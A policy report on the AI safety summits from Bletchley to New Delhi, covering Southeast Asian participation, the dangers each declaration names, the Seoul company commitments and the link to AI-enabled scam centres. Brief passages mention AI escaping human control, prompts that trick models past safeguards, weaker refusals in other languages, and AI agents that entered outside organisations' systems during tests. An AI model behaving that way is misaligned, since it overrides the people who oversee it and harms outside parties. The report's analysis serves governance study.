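| Country | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Indonesia | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Philippines | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cambodia | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
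| Thailand | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Myanmar | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Vietnam, Laos, Malaysia, Brunei, Timor-Leste | No | No | No | No | No |

Singapore has been by far the most prominent Southeast Asian country at the summits. Ee and Kraprayoon (2025) point out in *AI safety needs Southeast Asia's expertise and engagement* that Singapore chaired a session at Bletchley, while Thailand and Vietnam did not attend the summit. At Seoul, Singapore was the only country in the region to join the leaders' declaration.

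Glimpse from the Globe's *Missing SEA(t)*, an article in a student foreign affairs journal, wrongly says that Singapore sent the only Southeast Asian delegation to the Seoul summit. Indonesia and the Philippines endorsed the ministers' statement on the second day, and the Japanese ministry lists the Philippines among the main participants in the ministers' sessions. Indonesia is not on that list, but the list is incomplete, so it is less certain whether an Indonesian official attended.

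Singapore's place among the leaders still gave it a part in planning the network of AI safety institutes, which Indonesia and the Philippines did not get. By November 2024, according to Ee and Kraprayoon, Singapore's institute was taking part in the first pilot of joint international model testing with its American and British counterparts. Indonesia and the Philippines endorsed a statement in which ministers planned to share testing methods "through our AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", a plan that is less useful to a country without such an institute.

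The Southeast Asian countries that endorsed the Paris declaration were Cambodia, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. The declaration also mentions a forum on AI ethics that Thailand was to host with UNESCO. But the nine founding members of the summit's platform for public-interest AI came from Africa, Europe, Chile and India, with none from Southeast Asia.

New Delhi had the most endorsers from the region, with five. They include Cambodia and Myanmar, two of the three countries where the scam centres are concentrated. A future host could at least approach both governments about the centres, since they are already involved in the summits. Laos, the third country, has endorsed nothing in the series, and Thailand, Vietnam and Malaysia are also missing from the New Delhi list. Thailand's absence matters because it borders Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, so any regional plan on scam centres would need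 its help.

*Missing SEA(t)* offers several reasons why so many of these countries have stayed away, of which the invitation rules are the most convincing for the first two summits. Governments could join these meetings of fewer than thirty countries only if the host invited them, and Seoul reused the Bletchley list. Ee and Kraprayoon similarly class the summits with the "club-based processes" in which a handful of countries make decisions that affect everyone. Invitation rules do not explain the gaps at New Delhi, where 90 countries endorsed the declaration and India was still adding names after the summit closed.

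Glimpse from the Globe also argues that hosts invite countries with advanced AI research, and that most Southeast Asian countries spend less than 1% of GDP on research and development. This explanation fits the record badly, since Kenya and Rwanda were at Bletchley and neither is a research power. In the 2022 scores the article quotes for how ready governments were to use AI, Malaysia got 67.4 and Cambodia 31.2, yet Cambodia has endorsed two of the declarations and Malaysia none. Limited capacity may matter in another way, because a ministry with a few overworked officials will struggle to follow months of drafting. That would affect Laos much more than Malaysia.

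Southeast Asian governments do worry that joining a summit that looks American or Chinese will offend the other side, but this is a weak explanation for staying away. China endorsed the texts at Bletchley, Paris and New Delhi, and the United States also endorsed the one at New Delhi, where signing alongside both hardly signals a preference. Indonesia, which has a long tradition of non-alignment, has endorsed a text at every summit, including the one at Seoul that China declined.

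Cost and visas affect who attends a summit more than who endorses its statement. A government can endorse from its own capital at almost no expense, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration. For an anti-trafficking group in Manila or Phnom Penh, the air fare and a week of hotel bills in Geneva could determine whether it attends.

The most likely explanation for why Thailand, Vietnam, Laos and Malaysia did not endorse the New Delhi declaration is that it was a low priority for them, since they could have added their names afterwards, as Colombia did. Holidays may also have played some part. Lunar New Year is the main holiday in Vietnam, and Malaysia observes both Lunar New Year and Ramadan. However, Singapore and Indonesia also observe both, and they endorsed the declaration.

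## Which dangers do the summit declarations name?

None of the summit declarations so far mentions fraud, scams or cybercrime. At Bletchley, governments named more dangers than at any later summit, and they were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. In New Delhi they named only two of the twelve dangers compared below: AI's energy use and unequal access to the technology.

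The comparison covers five texts from four summits, because leaders and ministers endorsed separate texts at Seoul. The UK government hosts the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul leaders' declaration online, and Japan's communications ministry hosts the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The Paris statement is on the Prime Minister of Canada's website, and the New Delhi Declaration is on the website of the Embassy of India in Belgrade.

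### How the texts compare

A danger counts as "named" in the table if the text, on an ordinary reading, identifies it as a problem. General words such as "misuse", "security" or "trustworthy" are not enough.

The mark is "action" if the endorsers also promise, plan or ask for steps to address the danger, or refer to a specific initiative that addresses it. The action may be vague or voluntary, and it may cover a limited group of dangers, such as the risks of frontier AI, if the text puts this danger in that group. A promise about all AI risks together does not count, and neither does a remark that a problem needs attention.

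| Danger | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul leaders 2024 | Seoul ministers 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Action | Absent | Action | Absent | Absent |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Action (biology only) | Absent | Action | Absent | Absent |
| Cyberattack | Action | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Disinformation | Action | Absent | Absent | Action | Absent |
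| Fraud and scams | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Other crime | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Sexual deepfakes | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Bias | Named | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Surveillance | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Job loss | Absent | Absent | Absent | Action | Absent |
| Energy use | Absent | Absent | Action | Action | Action |
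| Unequal access | Named | Action | Action | Action | Action |

The cyberattack row shows how the rule works. At Bletchley, governments named the danger when they said they were "especially concerned" about frontier AI risks in "domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". They also set out an agenda for frontier AI risks that includes safety testing tools and better ways to evaluate models. Cybersecurity is one of those risks, so the mark is "action".

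The Seoul leaders' text counts as "absent" because it mentions only risks in general. The Seoul ministers' text is also "absent". It lists "malicious adversarial attacks" among the things to consider when judging a model, but these are attacks on the model itself, such as prompts that trick it into ignoring its safeguards, rather than attacks carried out with AI. In Paris, governments wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", and in New Delhi they recognised "the importance of security in AI systems", but both phrases are too general to count.

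Some of the other marks are debatable. The Bletchley governments wrote "biotechnology" rather than "biological weapons", but they were discussing deliberate misuse, so the meaning is fairly clear. They also listed "bias mitigation" among matters that needed addressing but didn't say who would do it, so bias counts only as "named".

Job loss is the hardest row to mark. The Paris endorsers wrote about the "impacts of AI in the job market" and wanted a network of observatories to study them. Those impacts include job losses but could equally include new jobs, so a stricter reader would mark Paris "absent". The Seoul ministers and the New Delhi endorsers wrote about retraining workers but didn't say that anyone might lose a job, so their texts are marked "absent".

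The standard for "action" is also low. The Paris endorsers promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", a diplomatic term that covers disinformation. This promise receives the same mark as their plan for the observatories.

The table has no row for military dangers because the summits have left these to other meetings. A footnote in the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which EU governments received three days before the Paris summit, limits the text to civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits".

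### From weapons to electricity

The first three rows of the table list the severe dangers that the Bletchley summit was held to address. Governments there asked developers to be open about their plans for preventing misuse and loss of control.

Six months later, the Seoul ministers were more specific about two of these dangers, escape from human oversight and chemical or biological weapons. They cited the treaties that ban such weapons and referred to models that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors", a phrase that covers a terrorist group but not a government's own weapons programme. But they left out cybersecurity and disinformation, which nearly the same governments had singled out at Bletchley.

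In the Paris declaration, governments no longer named severe dangers. They listed safety among many questions for a "global reflection" and praised the earlier summits' work on it, but did not say which dangers they meant. They were more specific about the economy and the environment. Besides the job observatories, they welcomed a plan for an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency. Nick Moës, who runs the AI governance group The Future Society, called the energy observatory an "important step forward" in Transformer's *Leaked*, an article that published a draft of the Paris text before the summit.

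The New Delhi endorsers discussed danger mainly under the heading "Secure and Trusted AI". They wrote that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", and they recognised the importance of security, voluntary industry measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". They did not say who or what threatens security. They were clearer about energy, acknowledging AI's "growing demands" and pointing to voluntary principles for more efficient systems. They also took note of a voluntary charter for widening access to AI resources.

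CEPA's *AI summitry growth beats safety*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, correctly notes that the words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the New Delhi Declaration. The word "risk" or "risks", including in compounds such as "risk-based", occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, 4 times in the Seoul leaders' declaration, 22 times in the ministers' statement and once in the Paris statement. The New Delhi text also omits "human rights", a phrase used in all four earlier texts.

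These counts are a good guide to a declaration's tone, but they don't reliably show how many dangers it names. The Seoul ministers used "risk" more often than the Bletchley governments but named fewer dangers, four compared with six. The Paris endorsers used the word once and also named four.

### The nearest wording to fraud

Since a general phrase can cover a particular crime without naming it, it is worth checking how close each text comes to fraud.

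At Bletchley, governments noted that AI could "manipulate content or generate deceptive content", which could describe a cloned voice in a scam call, a fake campaign video or a forged photograph. They listed this danger in the paragraph on everyday risks, outside the part on frontier AI, and attached no specific action to it. The frontier part mentions "intentional misuse", which is broad enough to include fraud, but the examples that follow are cybersecurity and biotechnology.

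The Seoul leaders wrote nothing about misuse, but their ministers told developers and governments to consider "foreseeable uses and misuses" when assessing a frontier model. The ministers' only examples of severe risk were weapons and escape from oversight, though they did not say the list was complete. Governments could have argued later that a model capable of running thousands of scams at once also posed a severe risk. They would have had to show that the harm was comparable to those examples and came from a frontier model.

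The Paris text does not contain the word "misuse". The nearest phrase is "protection of consumers", which appears next to intellectual property in the long list of questions for global reflection. Many scam victims are consumers, but consumer protection usually means rules for legitimate businesses, such as those on misleading advertisements and faulty products, while criminal gangs running scams from guarded compounds are a matter for the police.

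The New Delhi declaration omitted even this phrase and kept only the passage on security. A government could cite that passage to support work on scams or, just as easily, the protection of data centres from spies.

The declarations never mentioned fraud or sexual deepfakes. Governments later removed the general language on misuse, which had given a government some basis for raising either. Surveillance is slightly different, since the Bletchley and Seoul texts mention privacy, but privacy includes much else, such as a company's careless handling of customer records.

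An earlier declaration from New Delhi had stronger wording. Ministers of the Global Partnership on AI met there in July 2024 and acknowledged AI risks that included "potential malicious uses" (GPAI, 2024). Under the rule used here, this phrase is too general to count as naming fraud. But the ministers did at least recognise that some people will use AI to hurt others, which the endorsers of the summit declaration did not do nineteen months later.

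### Why wording gets broader as endorsers multiply

Any government can refuse to endorse a declaration, so a host that wants many endorsements has a reason to remove phrases that any government dislikes. Drafters can cut such a phrase, replace it with a broader one that each government can interpret in its own way, or keep the subject and choose a weaker verb. Leaked drafts contain examples of all three.

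The Bletchley drafters broadened the declaration's warning about losing control of AI. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reports that a draft of 16 October 2023 warned of systems that "may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control". The final text refers instead to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". This wording covers both a machine that pursues power and one that misunderstands its instructions, so a government that thought the first idea far-fetched could still endorse the text. The drafters also changed "the most dangerous capabilities" of AI models to "the most significant capabilities", but they kept the word "catastrophic", which mattered most to the British hosts.

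An early draft of the Paris declaration committed governments to "a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary commitments from Bletchley and Seoul, as Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* for the regulatory news service MLex. In the final text, governments only "note" those commitments. eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, explains that in diplomatic language "noted" is only slightly better than ignoring something, and well short of supporting it. The drafters also cut a reference to the network of AI safety institutes. Hersey (2025), in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*, found that successive drafts had also scaled back ambitions on human rights, job protection and the environment. The text therefore lost detail on present harms as well as on the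 severe risks of frontier AI.

Most of the changes were made before the leaders arrived. The draft that Transformer published, dated 30 January 2025, eleven days before the summit, already had the weaker verb. The drafts show what changed, but not which governments asked for the changes.

Declarations with more endorsers generally named fewer dangers. The Bletchley text had 29 endorsers at the time, counting the EU, and named six of the twelve dangers. The Seoul ministers' text had 28 endorsers and named four, the Paris text had 60 and named four, and the New Delhi text had about 90 and named two.

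The Seoul leaders' declaration is a clear exception. Only eleven leaders endorsed it, most of them close allies, yet it names just one danger, the "AI and digital divides" between and within countries. The leaders probably didn't need to be specific, because their ministers were meeting the next day to work out the details. The declaration complicates the case Velasco and colleagues make for a small group of countries with advanced AI industries. A small group may find it easier to agree on precise wording, but it will do so only if its members want to.

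The hosts' aims are another explanation. Britain wanted other governments to recognise the possibility of catastrophic harm. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, the chief organiser of France's summit, had dismissed such dangers as "science fiction". France would probably have written a text with little about frontier risks even for ten governments. The hosts' themes widened over the same years as the guest lists grew, and five texts are too few to separate the two effects. The effects may also be connected, because a host that wants a large summit has to choose a theme that interests everybody. CSIS, a think tank, judged in *France's AI Action Summit* that consensus had become much harder to reach in Paris.

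The New Delhi summit is the clearest example of a host seeking more signatories. India planned to release the declaration on Friday 20 February 2026 but delayed it by a day. "We are just trying to maximise the number", the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told reporters, according to eNCA's *AI summit statement delayed to 'maximise' signatories* (2026). He had more than 70 endorsers and hoped for over 80.

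The declaration's wording was already broad enough for the last signatories, and India did not weaken it to get them to sign. The draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), dated 10 February, has the same passage on security as the final text, and its other passages differ only in small corrections of grammar and spelling. But that draft was already a revision, so governments may have objected to stronger language earlier.

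The return of the United States also fits this account. Before the Paris summit, Transformer predicted that the Trump administration might refuse to endorse a text so focused on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability, and it did. The New Delhi text, which the United States endorsed, does not use any form of these words. The Indian drafters may have left them out because of that refusal, although no official has said so.

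Drafters can also lose endorsers by being vague. Britain declined to endorse the Paris text partly because it found the wording too unclear.

Critics and supporters disagree about the value of the New Delhi text. Amba Kak, co-director of the AI Now Institute, called it "another round of generic voluntary promises" in Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026). She thought the wide endorsement, especially by the United States, showed that the AI industry approved of the agenda. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who campaigns for AI safety, told the same reporters that the commitments were "not completely inconsequential" and that having any at all mattered most. His argument is stronger for energy and access, where the endorsers at least pointed to specific voluntary principles and a charter. It is weaker for security, because a government that wanted to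 hold others to the text would first have to get them to agree on which threats it covers.

### What governments discussed but left out

A danger missing from a declaration may still have come up at the summit. Crime, for example, came up at least three times at Bletchley, though the declaration does not name it.

The British Academy held one of the discussions that fed into the summit, and its *Roundtable Possibilities of AI for the public good Summary* lists financial crime and cybercrime among the existing dangers that language models could make much worse. On the summit's first day, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University chaired a roundtable on how frontier AI would affect society, and its subjects included "crime and online safety". The next day, the UK government published the chair's summary of the whole summit, which recorded concern about "AI-enabled misuse in relation to crime".

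None of this reached the declaration, probably partly because of the timetable. Milligan and Deutsch reported that British officials wanted to finish the wording by 25 October, and the roundtables where ministers and experts discussed crime took place on 1 November. Diplomats had very likely settled the text by then.

The discussion of crime may also have been brief. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a collection of notes from the roundtables, has six points from Schaake's session, which cover democracy, human rights, better evaluations and public involvement, but not crime. Singapore's minister Josephine Teo, the only Southeast Asian chair, led a different roundtable on losing control of AI.

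The roundtable on misuse did discuss cyberattacks. Its participants thought GPT-4 and the other best models of the time, now three years old, made attacks "slightly easier" for less skilled offenders, and that the danger would grow.

RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, describes hurriedly arranged presentations in hotels around the city, where participating organisations discussed new security threats. The Paris statement does not mention these presentations. The commentary also describes the talk of current harms as "notably muted".

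The New Delhi declaration also left out harms discussed at the summit. It named neither job losses nor online abuse, though The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) lists both among the hot topics there. Online abuse can include sexual deepfakes and some kinds of blackmail, so the talks covered harms fairly close to those of the scam centres.

News reports can also make a declaration seem more specific than it is. Dawn reported that the New Delhi text "struck a cautious tone on AI safety risks, from misinformation and surveillance" to dangerous new pathogens, but the declaration mentions none of these. The reporter seems to have added them to explain what "security aspects" might mean, though the phrase could just as reasonably include fraud.

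## What has come of the safety promises made at the summits?

Companies and governments made their most specific safety promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 and have only partly kept them. Twenty companies eventually joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Twelve of them had published a safety framework by December 2025, but some of the largest have weakened theirs. Governments planned to agree on shared risk thresholds, but the later declarations contain none. The network of AI safety institutes still meets, but its name no longer includes the word "safety".

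### The Frontier AI Safety Commitments

The first 16 companies promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the Paris summit in February 2025. The text released by the UK government lists eight promises, most of which describe a procedure. A company assesses the risks of a frontier model before releasing it and, where appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, and explains how it chose them. It then decides which safeguards will keep the model below those thresholds and what it will do if they fall short. In the extreme case, it will not develop or deploy the model at all. The other promises cover staff and resources, public transparency, and the role of outsiders in checking the company's work.

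The companies kept a good deal of freedom. Each sets its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate", and may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. The commitments apply only to frontier models, so they don't cover an older or smaller model that a scam centre might use.

Four more companies joined after the summit, bringing the total to 20. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that divides the 20 as follows.

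| Status | Among the first 16 | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published a related document only | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

Companies began publishing safety frameworks before the Seoul summit. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026). But the deadline set at Seoul probably encouraged others. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covered three frameworks in its first version, in August 2024, and twelve by December 2025.

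Many companies missed the deadline or met it only partly. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported eight days after the Paris summit that most of the 16, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not fully kept the promise. A company that published a framework could still fail the group's test by leaving something out.

Nine months later, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that eight of the 20 companies had no framework, including all three Chinese ones: Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The paper counted IBM and Samsung as having published nothing relevant. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, and Mistral still had no public framework in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the leading Chinese developers, never joined the commitments.

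Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to give a safety framework to the EU's AI Office. European officials may therefore see a safety framework from Mistral that the public can't.

### What the frameworks contain

Some of the published frameworks lack central parts of what the companies promised. METR checked all twelve for capability thresholds, conditions for halting a release, and conditions for halting development. Only six had all three: those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Cohere's framework had none.

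Independent reviewers have been fairly critical of the frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that matched its best-scoring peer on every criterion would reach 54%, so the fact that the science is young only partly explains the low scores.

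The same review found that companies often wrote that they "may consider" a step as important as pausing development, and left unclear who would decide. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most did very little to look for dangers outside a fixed list. These gaps make it hard for an outsider to predict what a company will do or to prove later that it broke a promise.

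Stelling and colleagues did this research at SaferAI, a nonprofit, and took their scoring criteria from an earlier paper that one of them, Siméon Campos, wrote with others. They scored only what companies had written down, so a careful company with a short document would score lower than one with a good document and careless engineers.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, also looks at companies' conduct. In its July 2026 index, seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came too close to a danger threshold. These are four of the six companies whose frameworks had all three elements in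 METR's survey. The index doesn't grade the other two, G42 and Microsoft.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and adapt. These are fair reasons to be cautious about the grades, but they matter less for the weakened pledges, which anyone can check by comparing versions of the companies' policies.

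Anthropic's earlier policies implied that it would stop training or releasing models if it could not keep their risks acceptably low. On 24 February 2026, three days after the New Delhi summit closed, it published a new version without that promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, sets out the company's reasoning. A developer that stops alone will fall behind less careful rivals, and may then lose its ability to do useful safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the admission would trigger very burdensome safeguards or a pause.

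Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to support it on balance. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors went ahead without similar safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing protections and added regular public reports on risk. But the company still largely evaluates its own work, and Williams and Freund worried that other firms would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments without offering anything in return.

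Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model if the company cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds. But Anthropic did publish its reasons, as the Seoul text requires of a company that changes its approach. Whether it broke the commitments depends on which passage carries more weight, and nobody has the authority to decide that.

These promises do little for victims of fraud. METR lists the dangers that each of the twelve frameworks covers, and fraud is not among them. Most companies chose biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research. Google DeepMind and Nvidia also include manipulation, the closest listed danger to fraud. A company could therefore keep every promise it made at Seoul without testing whether its model helps scammers.

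### Shared risk thresholds

Government ministers at Seoul aimed to have proposals for shared thresholds ready for discussion before the Paris summit, after consulting companies, academics and civil society, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*.

The discussion took place, but among experts, at a session on 7 February 2025 called *Thresholds for Frontier AI*. The UK's AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, brought together AI developers, EU officials and people from the nuclear and aviation industries. The organisers hoped the session would lead to "greater international consensus" on assessing risk.

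Governments might have wanted a threshold like the one in aviation, where American regulators require that the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely stay below one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of the Paris discussions, reports that participants thought this would be difficult to copy because AI systems change constantly, there is little data on past accidents, and a general-purpose model can cause harm in too many ways to count. Others objected that the nuclear industry had also been new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. The account ends with open questions, including what to do when a model crosses a threshold.

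Neither of the declarations since then contains a shared threshold. Anthropic's experience suggests that the problem is technical as well as political. The company found that its models had clearly approached some of its thresholds, but it often could not tell whether they had passed them. The models did well enough on quick tests of biological knowledge that the company could no longer argue the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that it was high. By the time longer studies were finished, more powerful models were available. Dozens of governments will find it even harder to agree on a threshold if a developer with full access to its own model is unsure whether it has passed one.

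The EU's code of practice is the nearest thing to a common rule. Companies that sign it must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. The method is roughly the same for all of them, but each company chooses where to set its levels. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Governments might find it easier to set thresholds for fraud than for some of the dangers they chose at Seoul. Participants in Paris warned against applying one standard to every danger, because cybercrime is well established while risks from autonomous AI are newer. Police and banks already record losses from scams, and governments could base a fraud threshold on those records. They have almost no past cases from which to estimate the chance of losing control of an AI system.

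### The institute network and the scientific report

The network of AI safety institutes has lasted better than the plan for thresholds. Ten countries and the EU agreed at Seoul to create it, as the UK government announced in *Global leaders agree to launch first international network of AI Safety Institutes*. The institutes launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to advance AI safety.

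The ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy backed the plan at Seoul but are not individual members. China is not a member, and neither are India and Switzerland, the hosts of the 2026 and 2027 summits. Singapore is the only member from Southeast Asia.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, members renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government said in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* that the new name reflects long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) describes the renaming as one of a series of similar changes.

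The network's new name describes its work fairly accurately. Members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a large machine learning conference, and completed their first guidance on best practice for independent organisations that test AI models. It explains how to choose a test that fits the question, make results comparable, and find out what a model can do at its best, as well as what records to keep.

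Three institutes also published their own advice, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a complete product in realistic conditions, not just the model inside it. The Canadian institute discussed which results evaluators should publish and which they should withhold because criminals could use them. The French institute advised evaluators with little money to start by asking which decision a test is supposed to inform.

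This is useful work, and members have also run joint tests, including some on fraud and in several languages. But the work is narrower than the plan leaders announced at Seoul, which included monitoring "AI harms and safety incidents". The British accounts of the network's meetings in 2025 and 2026 describe measurement and evaluation but don't mention tracking incidents. Members can tell a government how to test a model but cannot stop a company from releasing it.

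The International AI Safety Report, the review of published evidence that Britain commissioned from Yoshua Bengio, also continues. Governments resolved at Seoul to support further editions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites more than 1,100 sources, including several companies' safety frameworks and SaferAI's research on the quality of those frameworks. Unlike the summit declarations, it covers fraud.

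The report was supposed to give governments a common account of the risks. They could have used the 2026 edition in New Delhi, but the declaration they agreed there did not mention the report or any of the severe risks.

### What New Delhi added

The New Delhi summit produced two safety-related results, both voluntary. One is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI, which the declaration's endorsers "take note" of. The library could help a country that has no AI safety institute and few specialists, if the tools suit its languages and someone keeps them up to date. Governments did not promise to use or fund it.

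The other result is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which the Indian government announced with a group of companies. Participants include the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket as well as global firms, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The first commitment is to study how people use AI and publish the results in anonymous, combined form, Fortune reported. The second is to strengthen "multilingual and contextual evaluations", which test how well models work in different languages and settings.

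These promises are more modest than those from Seoul, since they don't require a company to set a threshold or hold back a model. In *Building momentum from Delhi to Geneva*, Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large AI companies, nevertheless welcomed the use of real-world data to understand the effects of AI. The data could reveal something about fraud if companies chose to report misuse, but they have little reason to report it because the Indian government wants the study to inform policy on jobs, skills and productivity.

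The language commitment may prove more valuable for safety. A model that refuses to help a scammer in English may agree in Khmer or Burmese, and a developer that tests only in English will not find out. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) called the commitment the first of its kind and credited years of research and advocacy. The paper, written in April, two months after the summit, praised the commitment itself but stressed that it is not binding. The useful evidence will be published test results for particular languages, detailed enough for others to repeat the tests.

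### Have the summits dropped safety?

Critics of the summits point to the change in themes since Bletchley and to the weakness of the texts. Some experts worried from the start that the Seoul commitments were voluntary, and the Paris summit's emphasis on opportunity disappointed people in civil society, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. In the industry, Anthropic also called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted more urgency, as the Future of Life Institute recorded. Anthropic's own later retreat makes this criticism a little awkward but also supports it, because the company gave slow government action as one of its reasons for changing its policy.

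Safety work has arguably moved from the summits to state and EU lawmakers, who have more power. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the EU has its AI Act and code of practice. California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and New York requires a report within 72 hours.

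Voluntary frameworks helped bring these laws about, as Anthropic says, and lawmakers clearly borrowed the idea of a published framework. The Seoul summit deserves some credit, because companies from several continents accepted the idea there before any of these laws required it.

But this reply covers only a few jurisdictions. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, and most of them have no such law or institute. California's law also relies heavily on frameworks that companies write themselves. If a framework is vague, regulators will find it hard to prove a violation, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as one. The laws also have the same gap as the frameworks. California and New York define a critical incident mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a scam that empties thousands of bank accounts would probably not qualify.

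Others defend the newer themes because access to AI and economic development matter to many governments at least as much as the risks of the most advanced models. This is a reasonable view for a country where few people can use the technology in their own language. Leaders at Seoul had already treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as connected goals, and the New Delhi commitment on languages serves both access and safety. Still, governments could have kept a paragraph on severe risks and added several on access.

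Wide endorsement also has value, particularly when it includes the United States and China, because it keeps both in a series of summits where a later host could propose something stronger. That is a reason for hope about future summits, but it is a weak defence of the last one. The United States endorsed a text with no safety obligations after refusing one that had very few, so its signature is weak evidence of support for safety.

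Events in 2026 partly tested these arguments. Between July and September, several leading companies disclosed or confirmed that their AI agents had entered outside organisations' systems during tests. In response, the companies changed their testing and safety rules, California sued OpenAI, and regulators such as the European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic. These visible responses fit the view that safety now depends mostly on institutions outside the summits. They also mean that a country without a strong regulator has to rely on the companies or on decisions made in Brussels and California.

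## How much harm do scam networks do, and what does AI add?

The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand lost between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion to scams in 2025, McPherson reported for Reuters. Criminal gangs also hold large numbers of people in scam centres and force them to carry out the fraud. AI helps the gangs translate, write messages and fake faces, but they still rely heavily on trafficked workers. Nobody has measured how much of the harm is due to AI.

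### How a scam centre works

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed accounts of work inside scam networks. The researchers interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and 30 had more senior or specialised jobs, such as compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found people through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, so the sample probably over-represents workers who got out. They focused on romance baiting, in which a scammer befriends or courts someone online for weeks and then persuades them to put money into a fake investment.

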